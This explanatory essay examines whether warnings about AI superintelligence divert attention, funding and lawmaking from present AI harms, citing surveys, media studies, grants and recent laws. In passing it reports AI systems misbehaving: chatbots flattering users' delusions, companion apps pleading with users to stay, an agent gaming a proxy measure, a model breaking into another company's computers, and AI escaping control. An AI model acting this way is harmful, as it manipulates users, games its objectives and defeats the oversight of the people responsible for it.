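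In the experiments, learning the correct answer made people much better at resisting a bad adviser, so a tool that checks a chatbot's answers might reduce misplaced trust more than a label saying that the chatbot is not human. This works best when someone can check the answer quickly, whereas a person who asks whether to leave their husband may not find out for years whether the advice was good.

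To limit attachment, developers could make chatbots do less to encourage a relationship. The British trial changed the chatbot's whole manner and found the cold versions just as helpful. Companies could also stop their apps from sending messages that plead with users to stay. Flourish, a wellness app that De Freitas and colleagues tested, did not use these tactics, so a companion app can do without them. The messages may also hurt business, since in the experiments they made people more inclined to give up the app and complain about it to others.

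Competition may push companies to make chatbots warmer. Kirk and colleagues analysed 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they became steadily more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was already fairly close to the moderate level of warmth that produced the most attachment in the trial. Developers usually train chatbots on people's reactions to single conversations, which is when warmth is most appealing. If they asked the same people again a month later, most of that advantage would be gone.

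## Whether talk of superintelligence diverts attention from present harms

Biased hospital software, faked video calls and companion apps that pressure users to stay would do harm even without talk of superintelligence. The critics' last premise is that such talk makes these harms harder to prevent by diverting attention, money and political effort.

In the Scientific American opinion piece *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argue that the real threat from AI is wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. They say company laboratories publish bad research on existential risk that serves to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and that neither regulators nor the public should be misled by it.

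In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema, James O'Sullivan calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He argues that company leaders make themselves look indispensable by warning of a catastrophe that only they can prevent. Meanwhile, he says, the discussion leaves out warehouse workers whose movements algorithms dictate. He thinks the prophecy has changed what journalists write, what young researchers study and what governments regulate.

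Mueller makes a similar charge in the subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence*, which calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". But O'Sullivan thinks the story helps companies escape regulation, while Mueller fears it will lead to too much. A government could make both mistakes at once by regulating imaginary systems harshly and leaving real ones alone, but evidence that it has made one wouldn't show that it has made the other.

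"Attention" can mean the public's worries, newspaper space, research money or legislators' time. An experiment can test whether hearing about the risk of extinction from AI makes people worry less about bias. Learning what journalists and researchers work on requires counting articles, grants and papers. The effect on laws is much harder to determine, because one would have to know what legislators would have done without the talk of superintelligence.

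### Public concern

The best evidence about public concern comes from two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three experiments with 10,800 people, which worked as follows:

1. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific. Nobody took part twice.
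2. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks from AI. A second group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' texts would differ in content rather than tone.
3. Everyone then rated statements about existential harms, immediate harms and benefits. Depending on the study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

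The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed people's ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance alone at the usual 5% level, so they corrected for this, and the last column uses the corrected results.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Statistically clear? |
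|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
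| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just short (*p* = 0.051) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The existential headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm also rose, though only one of those increases was clear. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen.

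The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. The drop might reflect diversion, since a biased hiring program may well seem minor to someone who has just read about extinction. But Study 3 repeated the question with more people and found a small rise. Its published *p*-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale would be hard to reconcile with that result. The average of the two studies, weighted equally, is a drop of about 0.16 points. The experiments therefore don't rule out a very small distraction effect, but they provide little evidence for one.

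People were also more worried about immediate harms to begin with. They rated immediate harm as more likely than existential harm, and AI as more capable of causing it. They rated the impact of the two about the same, even though extinction would presumably be worse than misinformation. Perhaps many people did not take the scenario literally, or gave high ratings to anything that sounded bad.

Participants in the survey read five short texts and answered questions in the same session, whereas the critics worry about the effect of years of coverage. By 2024 the control group had also been exposed to a year of headlines about extinction. If those headlines had already lowered people's concern about present harms, five more might not lower it much further.

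More importantly, the experiment did not make the two kinds of danger compete for attention. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may leave out one about hospital software, so its readers never learn about the software. In the experiment, the questions brought up immediate harms whatever people had read. Participants also rated the dangers on separate scales, so they could rate both highly, while a voter who writes one letter to a politician has to choose a subject.

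In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Freire and colleagues likewise think the result counts against a simple version of the claim that such talk diverts individuals' attention, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' agendas.

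Talk of extinction may not capture much public attention. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* describes a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The organisations behind the test want the public to demand regulation of AI, and they recommend talking about everyday harms to achieve this. If they are right, talk of extinction would be a poor way for a politician or company to distract voters.

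### The press

Complaints about press coverage of AI are easy to find. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* mentions articles illustrated with a robot from the *Terminator* films. It also mentions the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes of an "AI panic" in which journalists emphasize the risk of extinction. Such articles exist, but examples cannot show what share of the coverage they make up.

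Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023. They used a language model to identify the negative effects of AI described in the articles, which they grouped into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, followed by risks to legal rights, unsafe content and cognitive risks. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental risks.

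*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers the same period in six countries but uses different categories. Of the American articles, 37.3% dealt with socioeconomic or environmental harm, 31.1% with malicious use and 20.2% with discrimination or toxic content. Articles about an AI escaping control would fall into a category that made up 20.0%, but that category also includes ordinary failures and limitations of AI systems, so the share about superintelligence must be smaller.

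In all six countries, the least covered category was over-reliance on AI, unsafe use and loss of human agency, with an average of 8.3%. Misplaced trust in chatbots and dependence on them would fall into this category. Critics have reason to want more coverage of those harms, but extinction stories are unlikely to be why they get so little, since job losses, inequality and fraud get much more coverage than extinction.

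These counts have limits. The researchers could not retrieve most of the articles, often because of paywalls, and they counted a front-page story the same as a short item that few people read. An average over nearly three years could also hide a few weeks in the spring of 2023 when extinction dominated the news. However, *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a more recent analysis of three leading American newspapers, also found that they emphasised everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures.

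### Grants, papers and careers

Talk of superintelligence is more likely to divert funding than public concern, because money a foundation spends on one problem can't be spent on another. O'Sullivan points out that philanthropists connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible through careful calculation, have put large sums into AI safety. He argues that young researchers choose their subjects based on where the money and prestige are. This is plausible, and it would take researchers away from work on present harms, but he gives no figures for how many have switched subjects.

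In late 2023, Grunewald checked whether the extinction warnings of that spring had drawn interest and money away from present harms. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" had risen since the warnings, and searches for Bender, Timnit Gebru and other prominent critics had mostly held steady or risen. A simple statistical model linked more searches about existential risk to somewhat fewer about copyright and somewhat more about the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. It showed no clear effect for most topics. The model could easily have left out other reasons why searches rose or fell together.

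Funding grew for two groups that work on AI's present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it granted the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded and where Hanna is director of research, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on the present effects of AI.

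Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics. The check is also three years old. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so awards made in August 2023 may reflect earlier priorities. The figures do rule out the crudest form of the claim, that funding for critics of AI suddenly collapsed.

Funding for work on present harms can grow even as its share falls. Suppose it rose from $10 million to $15 million while funding for work on superintelligence rose from $10 million to $60 million. The share going to present harms would drop from a half to a fifth. Whether the extra $50 million for superintelligence counts as diverted depends on where it would have gone otherwise. A donor who wants to prevent extinction might have funded work on pandemics instead, and never considered biased software.

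Published papers show a similar pattern of two fields growing side by side. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. AI ethics deals mostly with injustice and present harm, while AI safety deals more with failures and dangerous capabilities. They used a language model to score each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both.

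By this measure, 95.4% of the papers did not engage with the other field in any depth, and most never mentioned it. Among the other 163 papers, 72 presented both sets of concerns without engaging with the other field's arguments, 59 tried to bring the fields together, and 32 attacked the other side. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to attack. The scores are rough, since the researchers' own ratings at first agreed only moderately with the model's, and the researchers changed some of their ratings after reading the model's explanations.

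The nearly equal numbers of papers do not show that the fields are the same size. The ethics papers came from two conferences, while the safety papers came from an existing collection and the work of 35 laboratories and individuals. Much of the safety work also has little to do with superintelligence. About a fifth of the papers that ignored the other field dealt with making systems robust, for example against deliberately misleading inputs. Counting all spending on "AI safety" as money for superintelligence therefore overstates how much is diverted from present harms.

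The name "AI safety" may divert attention from present harms more than the field's papers do. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that some researchers and organisations define AI safety by AGI and catastrophe, and so treat bias, privacy and economic harm as marginal, although these are plainly questions of safety in the ordinary sense. If a government then sets up an institute for "AI safety" and asks that field for advice, experts on biased software may be left out even if nobody intends it.

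### The four supposed effects

Swoboda and colleagues test the diversion claim by asking the same questions about each of the four effects in their Distraction Argument. Does the effect occur, does talk of existential risk cause it, and would it take attention from present harm? Their answers, based on evidence up to 2024, are roughly these:

| Supposed effect | Does it occur? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
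|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes | No evidence that it does | Not necessarily |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Partly | Probably not | It could |
| Companies frame the debate around future risks | Little evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | It could, if they played down present harm |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Little evidence | The evidence points the other way | It could in principle |

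Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm, since a product that impresses investors can also frighten people. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that alarm drove investment, though it could still have brought in some extra money.

As for executives, Swoboda and colleagues reply that many academics and others also signed the extinction statement, and that company leaders already had plenty of influence. They note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products. A critic could answer that AI executives do this too, by talking about a distant danger to make present ones look small. Swoboda and colleagues think that would be a risky strategy, because frightened voters might demand regulation now.

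Their weakest evidence concerns how companies frame the debate. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate and biased images in 2024, the company's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Whistleblowers complained that year that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks. Both cases show companies worrying about their reputations, but they don't show what company leaders usually emphasise to legislators. A company could apologise for a faulty product and still lobby about superintelligence.

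Finally, the argument assumes that these effects, if they occur, distract from present harm. Swoboda and colleagues object that attention to one danger of a technology can draw attention to its other dangers, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. For instance, cleaning biased and abusive material out of training data might help with present harms but do nothing to prevent extinction, so a regulator with a small budget might have to choose which danger to address.

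### Summits and laws

Diversion is more plausible among governments than among the people questioned in opinion surveys, because governments have limited staff and time. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that there is a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and those governments discuss. Their main examples are Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries discussed rules for AI. They think both prioritised speculative catastrophes over discrimination, exploited labour and environmental damage.

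They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories to show what was missing. The review shows that researchers had written about a wide range of problems, but it did not measure the two initiatives' agendas in the same way. The size of the gap, and whether talk of extinction caused it, remain matters of judgement.

The British summit still supports the critics' case fairly well. Of its four roundtables about risks, three covered topics related to existential risk and one covered threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to address present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, and compare it to a climate summit that concentrates on global warming rather than local air pollution. The comparison works only if somebody is dealing with present harms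 in the meantime.

Britain warned in the policy paper on its AI Safety Institute that AI could put unaccountable power in the hands of a few, and countries promised in a 2023 international declaration to protect dignity, privacy and human rights. *AI Safety* (2024) argues that the practical parts of such initiatives contained hardly any steps towards these goals.

The distinction between naming a harm and acting on it also explains why people read President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in opposite ways. Swoboda and colleagues cite the order as evidence that talk of superintelligence does not divert attention from present harms, because it covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. O'Sullivan cites it as evidence of diversion, because its strongest requirements applied to developers of very large models. Both descriptions of the order can be true. President Trump later rescinded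 it, so the dispute is now about what it would have achieved.

O'Sullivan's European example is less convincing. He notes that even the EU's AI Act, which regulates present harms, has a section on risks that general models may pose later. But one section in a long law about other things is poor evidence that governments have stopped addressing present harms.

Since then, both kinds of measure have advanced:

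| Measure | Main concern | What it does | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Severe risks from the most advanced models | Requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Requires safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
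| Illinois's SB 315 | The same | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | Fake sexual images of real people and AI-generated child abuse material | Prohibits such systems | Applies from December 2, 2026 |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Possible violations of consumer protection law | Demands documents and testimony from AI companies | Began in summer 2026 |

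*New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, describes the three state laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the audits. New York's publishing and reporting duties apply to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Laws of this kind would not have covered the biased hospital program, or a small company selling an app that digitally undresses people in photographs. If legislators passed only such laws, the critics would be right to complain.

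California and New York adopted rules for companion chatbots in 2025, the same year as their laws on the most advanced models. The ban on nudification apps, which the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), deals with a harm near the top of Hanna and Bender's list.

The American inquiry is harder to assign to one side. CBS News reports in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, much as Mueller would prefer. But a model that breaks into another company's computers also interests people who fear losing control of AI, so the same documents could help address both present harms and that fear.

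The EU has also delayed some protections against present harms. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment that introduced the nudification ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties cover software used in areas such as hiring, credit and education, where bias can do lasting damage. But the EU's stated reasons for the delay were unfinished technical standards and the burden on business. Those arguments may be a greater obstacle to protecting job applicants from biased software than talk of extinction is.

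Even when laws on superintelligence and laws on present harms advance together, one may have slowed the other. Suppose a legislature passes two laws on superintelligence and six on present harms in one year. Without the talk of superintelligence, it might have spent more time on present harms and passed eight laws about them. Or it might have paid less attention to AI altogether and passed only four. The talk diverted attention from present harms only in the first case, but the record of six laws is consistent with both.

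Tracking individual bills would give better evidence of diversion than counting laws. If a committee dropped a bill on hiring software to make time for one on advanced models, that would be direct evidence, and interviews with legislators' staff might uncover such cases. Researchers could also compare states that debated superintelligence with similar states that did not, but they would have to account for the likelihood that legislatures that take up one AI problem are more inclined to take up others.

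Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", has publicly said that he was wrong about the distraction argument, and he changed his mind before Hoes and Gilardi published their results. He thinks the fear about policy has not come true either, because campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics have benefited from each other's efforts despite being mostly unwilling to work together. He remains sceptical of superintelligence, so he has no obvious motive to excuse those who warn about it.

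### Diversion in the other direction

If discussing one subject can divert attention from another, calling superintelligence a myth could also divert attention from a real danger. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a 2023 editorial in Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The reply argues that the worse a disaster would be, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million deaths on average, before counting anyone not yet born.

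This is why a risk should not be ignored just because it is speculative. People also maintain fire brigades and flood defences for events that will probably not happen in a given year. But engineers can estimate the chance of a flood from past floods, and there are no past extinctions by AI to count. If the chance of extinction is one in a million instead, the average falls to eight thousand deaths, and no available evidence clearly favours either estimate of the chance. If governments took seriously every disaster that someone can imagine, they would have no way to set priorities.

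In the clearest legislative example, those who fear superintelligence lost. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. As Swoboda and colleagues recount, he objected partly that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive. He also worried about burdening the state's AI companies. The objection about smaller models, which helped to defeat the bill, resembles the concern of those who criticise talk of superintelligence. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems that year. The veto delayed regulation of catastrophic risks but didn't end it, as California passed the milder SB 53 a year later.

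Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction complain that campaigns about bias have made the word "safety" unwelcome in the Trump administration, making it harder to discuss losing control of AI. They have no better evidence for this than their opponents have for the claim that talk of superintelligence diverts attention from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's regressions test only whether existential headlines reduce concern about immediate harm. One of their groups read about immediate harm, so the same design could also test whether such reading reduces concern about existential risk.

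In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) ask for a change of emphasis without calling the danger from superintelligence a myth. They say they take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, but object that extreme hopes and fears about superintelligence get in the way of effective regulation. They want governments to concentrate on holding people accountable for AI. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years could agree with much of this.

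### Shared causes and remedies

Some present harms have the same cause as the failures people fear from more powerful systems. The hospital program, the agent with a bucket over its head and the chatbots that flatter people with delusions all did well on a convenient measure (cost, visible dryness and approval, respectively) that stood in for what mattered. A better way of telling a machine what people want would help with all three, and would matter even more for a very powerful machine.

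Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a good deal of overlap between AI ethics and AI safety research. Researchers in both fields worry that nobody can explain how a system reached its answer, that tests measure the wrong thing, and that governments lack suitable rules. Ethics researchers want an explanation so that someone refused a loan can challenge the decision. Safety researchers want to detect a dangerous plan before the system carries it out. The two may need different tools, but both need to understand what happens inside the model.

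The fields overlap most on human values. Some of the 59 papers that tried to connect them used a safety method, such as training a model on people's preferences, to address an ethical question, such as whose preferences should count. Other papers rejected the attempt, arguing that people's values conflict too much to combine into one target. None of the 59 addressed robustness against attacks, a common subject in safety research, so the two fields share only some of their problems.

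Present systems might also make other disasters more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how existing and near-future AI, without any superintelligence, could affect existential risks from already identified sources. On that view, some work on present harms is also work on existential risk, which makes it harder to divide a budget between present and future.

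Some sceptics go further and argue that dealing with familiar human failings would be enough. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty:

1. AI can threaten human existence only if people are careless, greedy, ignorant or malicious.
2. Reducing these failings would therefore reduce the risk.
3. Society already has good reasons to reduce them.
4. So there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence.

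Swoboda and colleagues agree that many serious risks depend on human failings, but they don't think the conclusion follows. Researchers may have to study how a superintelligence could escape control to find out which failings are dangerous, since engineers can't take precautions against dangers they don't know about. People could also cause a disaster together without any of them being obviously reckless, for example if several laboratories each published a harmless result and someone combined them. If that counted as a human failing, so would every accident with any technology, and the argument would no longer be specific to AI.

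Remedies for present harms and for the risks of superintelligence overlap most when they give outsiders information. An incident report can reveal that a chatbot encouraged a suicide or that a model broke into another company's computers. Whistleblower protection helps an employee who finds either problem, and an independent auditor could check for both. Legislators can adopt these measures without first settling when superintelligence will arrive, but the effect depends on what the law counts as an incident and which companies it covers. A law written only for catastrophes at the largest developers would not cover most of the harm that Hanna and Bender describe.
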